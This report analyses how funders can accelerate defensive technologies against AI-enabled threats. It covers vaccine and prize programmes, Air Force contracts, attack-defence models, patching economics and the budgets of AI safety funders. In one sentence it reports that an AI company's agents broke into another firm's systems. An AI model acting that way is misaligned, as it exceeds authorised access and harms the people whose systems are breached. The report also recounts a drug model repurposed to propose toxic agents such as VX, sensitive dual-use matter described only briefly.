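| Human feedback for AI | Yes, by months | No | – | Yes, it started the chatbot race earlier | Weak |

Leads that came from having a better AI model than the other side mostly lasted months. The security gains that lasted for years left attackers with less to attack. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only until others can find it too, unless they use that time to install a repair, which keeps working afterward.

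### Five explanations

Funders seem to do better when they can specify the product in advance. Gavi's donors could list the strains a vaccine had to cover, and got vaccines that covered them. Facebook's deepfake contest had an equally exact measure of success, but its winner did little better than guessing on clips from the internet. A specification is most useful when the problem stays the same for long enough, and new video generators appear every few months, while the important strains of a bacterium change over years.

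Protection also tends to last when people get it without having to decide anything. For example, hosting companies switched on encryption for their customers' websites. Signed photographs don't fit this pattern well, because a phone that signs every picture by default achieves little if platforms then delete the record.

Leads are often short when both sides use the same general model. Ordinary coding tools soon matched the AI Cyber Challenge systems at patching, and attackers can use such tools too. Defenders can also lose a lead when the two sides use separate systems, as deepfake detectors did. Even with a shared model, a manufacturer can have an advantage because it can give the model its product's source code, and an attacker usually can't.

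Paying for adoption helps most when people want a product but can't afford it. It made a large difference to the pneumococcal vaccine, and the lack of such money probably hurt DARPA's driverless trucks. But the AI Cyber Challenge finalists left much of their deployment money unclaimed, partly because some of the intended users saw no need for the tools.

Solar power's lead lasted partly because solar replaces coal and gas, and path dependence then makes further adoption more likely. The pneumococcal vaccine's protection has also lasted, even though the vaccine replaces nothing. Replacement may matter in a broader sense, since Rust replaces the kind of code that attackers' tools work on, though not the tools themselves.

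Of the five explanations, defaults and replacement fit the lasting cases best. But each explanation either applies to a case or doesn't, which allows 32 combinations, and the table has only twelve interventions. That is too few to show which explanation matters most.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Larger studies give a better idea of whether money can steer research at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets money aside for subjects it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the NIH's calls for proposals on those subjects to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

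One study compared the wording of each call with the wording of scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Similarity affected who applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an abstract of the 2018 working paper reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A change of that size is small. In an example from ACSH, an American science advocacy group, a scientist moves from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing one for another, and keeps the same laboratory animal. The exact price is uncertain. ACSH's summary of the working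 paper also mentions a premium of only about 65%, and the abstract of the published version calls the amount "substantial" without giving a figure.

According to ACSH, the grants raised publications by 16 to 24% but did not improve their quality, as measured by the journals, and many scientists returned to their old subjects when the money ended. Similarly, DARPA's deepfake detectors apparently stopped receiving updates when their programme closed. But Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

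Recruiting people early in their careers does not easily solve the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who change discipline are at a disadvantage even in PhD admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The paper also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions.

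A crisis can draw scientists into a new field much faster than a grant can. Clancy (2024) notes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that about 4–5% of papers published in 2020 concerned Covid-19, up from almost none in 2019. Those scientists had urgent reasons to switch, and many could no longer do their usual work. A funder who wants defences before a disaster can't count on either condition.

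### Open and specified topics in the US Air Force

The Air Force gives research contracts to small companies. It traditionally specified in great detail what it wanted, such as a durable, conductive replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the proposals were ranked by score. Companies just above the cutoff for an award should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

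| Outcome by early 2023 | Average in the sample | Increase from winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 17% | 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | 12 points |
| A patent | 11% | 8.9 points |

Winning a contract on a specified topic raised none of these. It did raise the chance of winning another award from the same programme, which suggests that some companies became specialists in getting grants. The open competitions attracted younger companies, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because open awards also helped companies that had earlier applied for specified topics. Winning did increase patenting when a specified topic was worded more loosely.

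These findings are evidence against the idea that a precise specification generally helps. The vaccine fund may have been an exception because its products were nearly finished and its donors knew what they needed. The Air Force, by contrast, often did not know what companies could offer.

The open competitions worked largely through dual-use products, which companies adapted from something they were already developing for private customers. Anduril, an early winner, later received at least $756 million in military contracts and competed to build drone aircraft. The Air Force wanted this kind of outcome, but military contracts, investment and patents do not measure protection.

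### Is the balance between attack and defence stable?

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would "probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". Clancy, who quotes him, replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. The leads in hacking and protein prediction were much shorter than a decade.

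Some optimists think a short lead matters less than people fear, because the balance between attack and defence has survived many technological revolutions. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in wars varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend, as when an invader has to hold the land it takes or a hacker has to protect his own computers.

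Critics reply that particular weapons clearly shifted the balance. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured them again in the First World War until tanks helped attackers to advance. War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance, since machine guns helped defenders but may have increased deaths because generals kept ordering attacks. And even if attack and defence have stayed roughly balanced between states, an individual can kill far more people with modern guns and explosives than anyone could with a sword.

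This last point seems decisive for AI misuse. Nuclear weapons gave attackers an enormous advantage, but only a few governments could build them, and those governments could deter one another. We can't infer from past stability between states what happens when a small group gains a comparable ability.

Other critics doubt that there is a single balance to measure. The Course Correct defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost, for one goal in one conflict. Suppose an attack by country A costs $3 billion and country B can stop it for $1 billion, while an attack by B costs $1 billion and A needs $6 billion to stop it. The two ratios are 3 and 1/6, and their product is 1/2. When the product is below 1, both countries get more for their money by attacking than by defending.

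A defensive technology changes only some of these ratios. Missile defences can make war more likely if a rival fears that its own weapons will soon be useless. This objection applies less to a hospital that repairs its software, because the repair threatens nobody.

### Clancy's case for faster science

If defenders always get new technology before attackers, speeding up all of science could help defence without anyone choosing which projects to fund. Clancy, who wrote his report as a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, formalises this idea with a few assumptions:

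- The stock of technological capabilities grows by a share *g* each year.
- A fixed share *s* of new capabilities is protective and a fixed share *o* is offensive.
- Large organisations get every capability at once, and everyone else gets it *T* years later.
- Only small groups attack.

Defenders then have the full current stock to work with, while attackers have the stock of *T* years ago, so

protective capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (*s* ÷ *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

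Suppose protective and offensive capabilities are equally common and the lead, *T*, is ten years. If the stock of capabilities grows by 3% a year, defenders have 1.34 protective capabilities for every offensive one that attackers can use, and at 6% they have 1.79. Faster growth raises this ratio even if most new capabilities are offensive, because it leaves attackers' tools further out of date.

AI can weaken this result by giving small groups early access. If it gives them a share *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes

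(*s* ÷ *o*) ÷ (*x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ (1 + *g*)^*T*)

With *x* at 90%, doubling growth from 3% to 6% raises the ratio only from 1.03 to 1.05. When *x* reaches 100%, growth makes no difference.

The result also depends on the lead staying the same length. If growth doubles to 6% but the lead shrinks from ten years to five, the ratio is still 1.34. A short lead can still matter if progress is very fast. With a seven-month lead and capabilities that double every year, the ratio is 1.5.

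The model assumes that only small groups attack, which is doubtful because governments run some of the most capable hacking operations. It also counts capabilities as soon as large organisations have them, whether or not those capabilities have protected anyone. And the number of offensive capabilities can grow even while the ratio rises, so the danger may still increase.

Clancy himself expects the benefit to be small. In his main calculations, faster science also lets people engineer dangerous new viruses sooner. He estimates that an extra year's worth of progress from better science would cut the yearly risk from such viruses by about 0.26%, based on how fast science has reduced ordinary deaths. To lower the overall risk of human extinction, it would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%, because the danger would also start a year earlier. He considers 0.26% a cautious estimate because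 science responds strongly to crises, but it is well below the 2% needed.

### More layers, more domains

How much better AI tools help defenders of software depends on how many flaws both sides can find. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarise earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *q* of them. The number that attackers find and defenders miss is

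100 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have 9 left to use on average. If each side finds 50%, they have 25, and at 90% they have 9 again. As both sides' tools improve, the number of flaws attackers can use therefore rises at first and then falls.

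But this assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a third, attackers have 63 usable flaws at the 90% level. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations are in roughly this position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Businesses without these protections got away with weak security partly because skilled criminals were scarce, and AI is making those criminals' skills easier to acquire.

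Organisations that do invest can gain a great deal from layers of defence. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If there are *N* independent attacks,

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach to about 0.1% against five attacks. Keeping it that low against five million attacks would take 27 such defences, so a millionfold increase in attacks requires fewer than three times as many defences.

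Real defences are less independent than this. If several of them contain the same open-source component, one flaw in it can defeat them all. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure. These attackers need a number of attempts that grows only in proportion to the number of defences, so the defender has to detect and remove them before they finish.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object more generally that defence would have to succeed against every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and that some, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to stop. Threats of retaliation would not deter a suicidal terrorist, so defenders would have to block each weapon directly. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development.

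Extra layers of defence make a target harder to attack because an attacker has to get through all of them, but extra domains to defend help the attacker, who can choose the least protected one. If defence had an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each of five domains, it would have only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but a weaker one against paying for it, because success in four domains would still prevent harm there. Barnett and Scher also accept that the approach may avoid some risks.

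### The failures that nobody studies

Successes attract more research than failures, so the well-known cases make targeted acceleration look more effective than it is. Suppose funders make 100 attempts and 10 succeed. If researchers write about 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the literature contains 8 successes and 9 failures. A reader would conclude that nearly half of such attempts succeed, when only 10% do.

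Most of the interventions in the table are there because someone wrote about them at length. That favours successes, such as AlphaFold, and expensive disappointments, such as the anthrax vaccine that VaxGen never delivered. The table may miss small failures, since a small grant for a security tool that nobody installed would probably get little more than a line in an annual report.

Studies that include the losers avoid much of this problem. Howell and colleagues had records of every applicant, so they could see that the specified contracts achieved little, even though some winners did well afterwards. The study of the English farm shows also counted the forgotten prizes, and its results are less encouraging than the story of Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race.

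In security, the bias can also run the other way and hide successes. Breaches make the news, but an attack that fails because someone had already fixed the flaw usually leaves no trace. A programme that prevented a disaster could therefore have the same record as one that prevented none.

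## How an AI funder can choose what to accelerate

In 2026 the money available for protective and beneficial AI grew faster than the number of people who could decide how to spend it. Most figures funders publish are pledges, often spread over several years, so they are a poor measure of how much work is under way.

### Money promised and money paid

The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than those of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. Nearly all of that is OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, so the Foundation's wealth rises with the success of a company whose models add to the risks the Foundation wants to reduce.

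The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience" (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). The amount paid is well under 1% of its assets.

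Only part of this money is for defence. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and research on how AI affects young people. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced $100 million for medical research, mainly on Alzheimer's disease, and $50 million for 163 community groups, which it lists in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

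Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been doing this for much longer. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will probably commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far this year. These figures are also commitments, which can cover several years. For example, a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three years.

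Other programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and charities, had about £27 million by early 2026. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It also backs the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies set up in 2023. The fund has a little over $10 million in total, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

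The two largest funders are now short of staff. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its employees explain that they closed an open call for proposals so they could look for people to start new organisations. The OpenAI Foundation was advertising more than 20 jobs in August, and it had hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving.

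Funders with few staff tend to make large grants to people they already know. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, an established researcher in the field. This may well be a good grant, but the Air Force's experience suggests that funders can also learn a lot from companies they have never heard of. Finding those companies through an open call requires staff to read the applications.

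### Will the tool still matter, and will anyone use it?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue for speeding up selected AI tools, such as those for forecasting and negotiation. Their main worry is that general progress in AI will make this work obsolete, as happened when deep learning replaced older automatic translation programs. They recommend projects that bring benefits soon, because the near future is easier to predict, and good datasets rather than software built around one model. Developers can use a dataset to train later models, but instructions written to get around one model's weaknesses are useless once a new model no longer has them.

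They think a grant can sometimes be worthwhile despite market competition, because companies may take a year or two to fill a gap and a demonstration can show them that it is worth filling. They also see promise in steering how developers build AI, for example towards agents whose steps people can read. Such a change could last much longer than a single tool, because later systems build on it. It could also be far more expensive, since a funder would be competing with companies that spend billions on their preferred approach.

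Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, worries more about what happens after someone builds the tool. He sets out three steps: choose an area that matters, develop technologies there that favour defence, and get them to defenders. He thinks people neglect the last step. For example, researchers announce that a new biological model will speed up vaccine development, but often nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need it, whether it works better than what they already use, or whether they can get it running in less than a month.

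His remedy is to check demand beforehand, give users early prototypes, and measure how much the tool improves their work. Coefficient Giving seems to share some of this concern. Its $10–30 million funding call on AI and global health was explicitly not for building new AI tools, according to ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

Past attempts support both worries. General coding tools caught up with the AI Cyber Challenge's patching systems in about half a year, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would have predicted. The finalists also left $570,000 of deployment money unclaimed, as Moulange might have predicted. The two worries can conflict, because a quick project is less likely to become obsolete, but hospitals and government laboratories rarely adopt anything quickly. A funder can partly avoid this conflict by paying for the slow parts that any future tool will need, such as test equipment,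 staff training and permission to install updates.

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published The Launch Sequence, a list of projects that it wanted governments and charities to fund. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into safer languages such as Rust by 2030, at a cost of about $100 million, or about a dollar a line.

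Android's record suggests translating old code selectively. Flaws in Android are concentrated in new code, so translating all the old code would bring less benefit per line than writing new code in Rust. The best targets are probably old programs that read files or messages from strangers, as OpenSSL does, because attackers can reach them easily. By 2030 translation may cost almost nothing, in which case most of the $100 million should go to checking the results and persuading maintainers to accept them.

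### The case for restriction

Some people, such as Barnett and Scher, think slowing dangerous capabilities does more good than any of these projects. One argument is that delaying the spread of a dangerous model helps everyone, not only the organisations that receive a repair grant or use the repaired software.

Even Project Glasswing, the most direct test of accelerated defence, depended on restricting access. Its partners had a lead only because Anthropic kept the same model from everyone else.

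The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Moulange draws on work by the think tank RAND, which found that attackers have most of the advantages. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be made and delivered. One vial of a pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses, and an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens. If a tool helps vaccine designers and weapon designers equally, the attacker still has the advantage.

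He therefore asks funders to avoid tools that help attackers and defenders equally. Before any project starts, he would ask how long a major rival state would need to turn it into a weapon, and how long a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's former resources would need. He takes both questions from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive.

Moulange still prefers acceleration to restriction, and calls restriction unpalatable at best. His favoured example is software that traces an engineered pathogen to the laboratory it came from. He thinks it would deter attackers without helping them. Both claims are a little too strong. An attacker could test his design with the software and alter it until it no longer pointed to him, as forgers can do with deepfake detectors. The deterrent effect may also be limited, because years of genetic work in the anthrax case could not prove which flask the spores came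 from.

Restrictions also have a mixed record. Withholding AlphaFold 3 delayed other developers by about six months for most purposes, and leaving viruses out of a model's training data made it less useful to vaccine designers as well.

Nobody has compared a restriction and a defensive programme of the same cost. But restriction probably reduces risk more than defensive work does where defences take years to build and a few suppliers control something that attackers need. Synthetic DNA meets both conditions. Nearly all the suppliers in the MIT test filled the disguised orders, so a legal duty to screen would probably achieve more than better screening software. Restricting AI models that can find software flaws mostly delays attackers by months, because many developers can train a capable model.

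### Matching the instrument to the problem

| Instrument | When the evidence favours it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase guarantee | The product is nearly finished, easy to specify and too expensive for its users | Pays for something that was coming anyway |
| Prize | Nobody knows who can solve the problem, and a test can show who has | Attracts entrants but no buyers |
| Grant | The work has no customers, or nobody can specify the result | Work stops when the money does |
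| Dataset | Many groups need the same facts, and the facts stay true | Goes out of date, or helps harmful uses too |
| Model credits | Users have the skill to use a model but not the money | Produces more findings than anyone can act on |
| Early access | The model is far ahead and its users can act within months | Leaves out those who most need help |
| Paid adoption | The tool works and people want it | Users see no need, or can't get permission |

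Datasets are probably the most promising of the tools that funders have started to use more. The Protein Data Bank and the CASP contest helped make AlphaFold possible, though nobody planned it. The OpenAI Foundation is now trying to repeat this deliberately. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million in grants for shared biological data.

One grant goes to OpenADMET, which studies how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. It will measure these properties for many small molecules, publish the data, and run contests in which teams predict results they haven't seen. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers could not predict these properties, so the project is closer to what actually slows drug development than AlphaFold was. Another grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files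 of abandoned drugs so that other companies can avoid repeating the same failures.

Mahajan and Trefethen look for data that are scarce, that measure something directly, or that follow one biological process through several steps. A funder worried about misuse would also ask how the data could help an attacker. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. In six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that it predicted would be deadlier. Better public data on toxicity would improve such a model for either purpose.

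Model credits are the fastest support an AI company can offer, since it already has the product. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the help goes to American operators first and later to other countries, and that the company was under scrutiny after its own agents broke into another firm's systems.

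Access valued at list price costs OpenAI less than the headline figure, and it helps a water utility only if someone there has time to use it. The training and support may therefore be more valuable than the access, and it would be useful for OpenAI to publish how the billion is split between the two.

Early access has begun to reach biology as well. Moulange complained that colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI has since started its Rosalind Biodefense programme, to which academic, non-profit and small commercial teams can apply. Free access removes the price barrier, but a government laboratory with secret data may still be unable to connect to an outside model.

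Funders can also provide computing power directly. *Open roles*, a job notice from the OpenAI Foundation, describes a role that involves buying or renting it for groups in the resilience programme. Researchers need it to run large experiments, and unlike credits for one company's model, it lets them study whichever model they like. Computing power helps least where too few people are available to review and install repairs.

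### What a purchase guarantee for AI could buy

No large funder appears to have offered an advance market commitment for a protective AI product. The closest proposal is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It suggested that the US government promise chipmakers export permission instead of money. A company that built AI chips with secure mechanisms for enforcing limits on their use could sell them in markets that export controls would otherwise close. This would cost the government little, and the reward for the company could be very large.

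The difficulty is specifying "secure". A committee can check which strains a vaccine covers, but these chips would have to resist skilled engineers who own them and can take them apart. Testers can't show that a chip has no weaknesses, and if somebody found one after export, the government could not get the chips back.

A guarantee for software defence could avoid this problem by paying for a result that an outsider can observe. Suppose a fund offered security companies $4,000 a month for each small hospital where they repaired every flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An independent auditor would scan the hospitals' networks to check. For 1,000 hospitals, this would cost $48 million a year, about a twentieth of OpenAI's pledge. The specification would stay valid when the tools changed because it would not need to mention AI, just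 as Germany's solar law did not say how a panel should work.

Companies would still find ways to exploit this, such as signing up hospitals with new equipment and leaving out those with old scanners, so the fund would have to pay more for difficult cases or assign the hospitals itself. A company might also rush out an update that took patient records offline, and the contract should reduce the payment if that happens. The fund would also have to guarantee a firm number of hospitals from the start to avoid the weakness of Gavi's small purchase guarantees.

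### More time or faster repairs?

A funder can use a simple formula to help choose between a longer lead and faster repair. If defenders fix a fraction *f* of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after a lead of *L* months is (1 − *f*)^*L*. At a repair rate of 10% a month, 59% of the flaws are still open after a five-month lead. Doubling the lead to ten months reduces that to 35%, and doubling the repair rate to 20% instead reduces it to 33%. These results are so close that the choice depends on which option costs less.

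With 1,000 flaws, doubling the repair rate would fix about 260 more of them before the attackers arrive. The best teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent $2,000 to $3,000 on computing for each flaw they found and patched. If expert review and a proper release brought the total to $10,000 per flaw, the extra repairs would cost about $2.6 million.

A longer lead saves little of this money, because it protects people only if somebody uses the extra months to make repairs. Doubling the lead requires about 240 extra repairs, which would cost $2.4 million, plus the cost of holding back a model. A charity can't buy that delay, because only AI companies and governments can bring it about. On these assumptions, faster repair is cheaper.

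Slow installation reverses the ranking. If users take three months to install a fix, only fixes finished at least three months before the lead ends will protect them in time. A five-month lead therefore leaves two months to finish fixes.

| Choice | Open flaws, instant installation | Open flaws, three months to install |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fixed a month, five-month lead | 59% | 81% |
| Lead doubled to ten months | 35% | 48% |
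| Repair rate doubled to 20% | 33% | 64% |
| Installation cut to one month | – | 66% |
| Repair rate doubled and installation cut to one month | – | 41% |

When installation is slow, a longer lead is much better than faster repair alone. But a funder who can't affect the lead does even better by paying for both repair and installation. Moody's figure of three months to patch exploited flaws suggests the right-hand column is closer to ordinary practice.

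Two other conditions could change the answer. The money may not double the repair rate, because only a limited number of people know a particular piece of code. If it raised the rate only to 14%, 47% of flaws would stay open even with instant installation, and a longer lead would be the better choice. But a longer lead may not last, since a single developer can end it by releasing an open-weight model. If installation takes three months and there is an even chance that the extra five months never come, an average of 64% of flaws would stay open, the same as from doubling the repair rate.

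### What to measure from the first day

A funder can't reconstruct most of this evidence later. Kremer and colleagues had to use the rotavirus vaccine as a comparison because nobody had set up a better comparison when the pneumococcal scheme began.

The easiest precaution is to score every application and keep the scores, including those of rejected applicants. Howell and colleagues used such scores to compare companies just above and below the Air Force's cutoff. Coefficient Giving turns down many good proposals, so it already has a possible comparison group. It now also approves some grants very quickly. A $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Recording a score and a forecast of what the grant will achieve would add perhaps an hour.

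When more organisations want help than a programme can serve, the funder can choose at random who goes first. Suppose 400 water utilities apply for free security help, and a random half get it this year and the rest next year. If about a third of utilities would install urgent updates within two weeks without help, this trial could reliably detect a rise of about 13 percentage points in that share.

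The funder could not tell whether the help prevented break-ins, because they are too rare. If 4% of utilities had a break-in each year and the help halved that, the funder would need about 1,100 utilities in each group to detect the difference. In a programme of ordinary size, the funder should therefore measure something closely related to protection, such as how quickly utilities install fixes, and collect reports of break-ins as supporting evidence.

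Moulange wants similar randomised trials for expert biological defenders. Because there are few such experts, it may work better to randomise tasks instead of people. Each expert would do some tasks with the new tool and others with the best public model, in random order. The funder should repeat the comparison every few months, using the best public model at the time. If the public model catches up, the funder can stop paying for the tool and spend the money on getting people to use the public model.

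For a security programme, the funder should record the dates when each flaw was found, confirmed and repaired, and when the repair was installed. Anthropic's public ledger showed that maintainers had a growing backlog of findings, but a count of repairs doesn't show how many computers received them. Dates for each stage would show which stage to pay for next. The funder should also count false alarms and the hours maintainers spend handling them, since that work falls on them rather than on the funder.

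A funder should also measure what attackers can do. Government testers such as AISI already check how well open-weight models attack simulated networks. A funder could pay them to run the same tests on each new open-weight model, which would show to within weeks when defenders lost their lead. It should also set aside money to check, a year or two after the last payment, whether the tool still receives updates and whether anyone still uses it.
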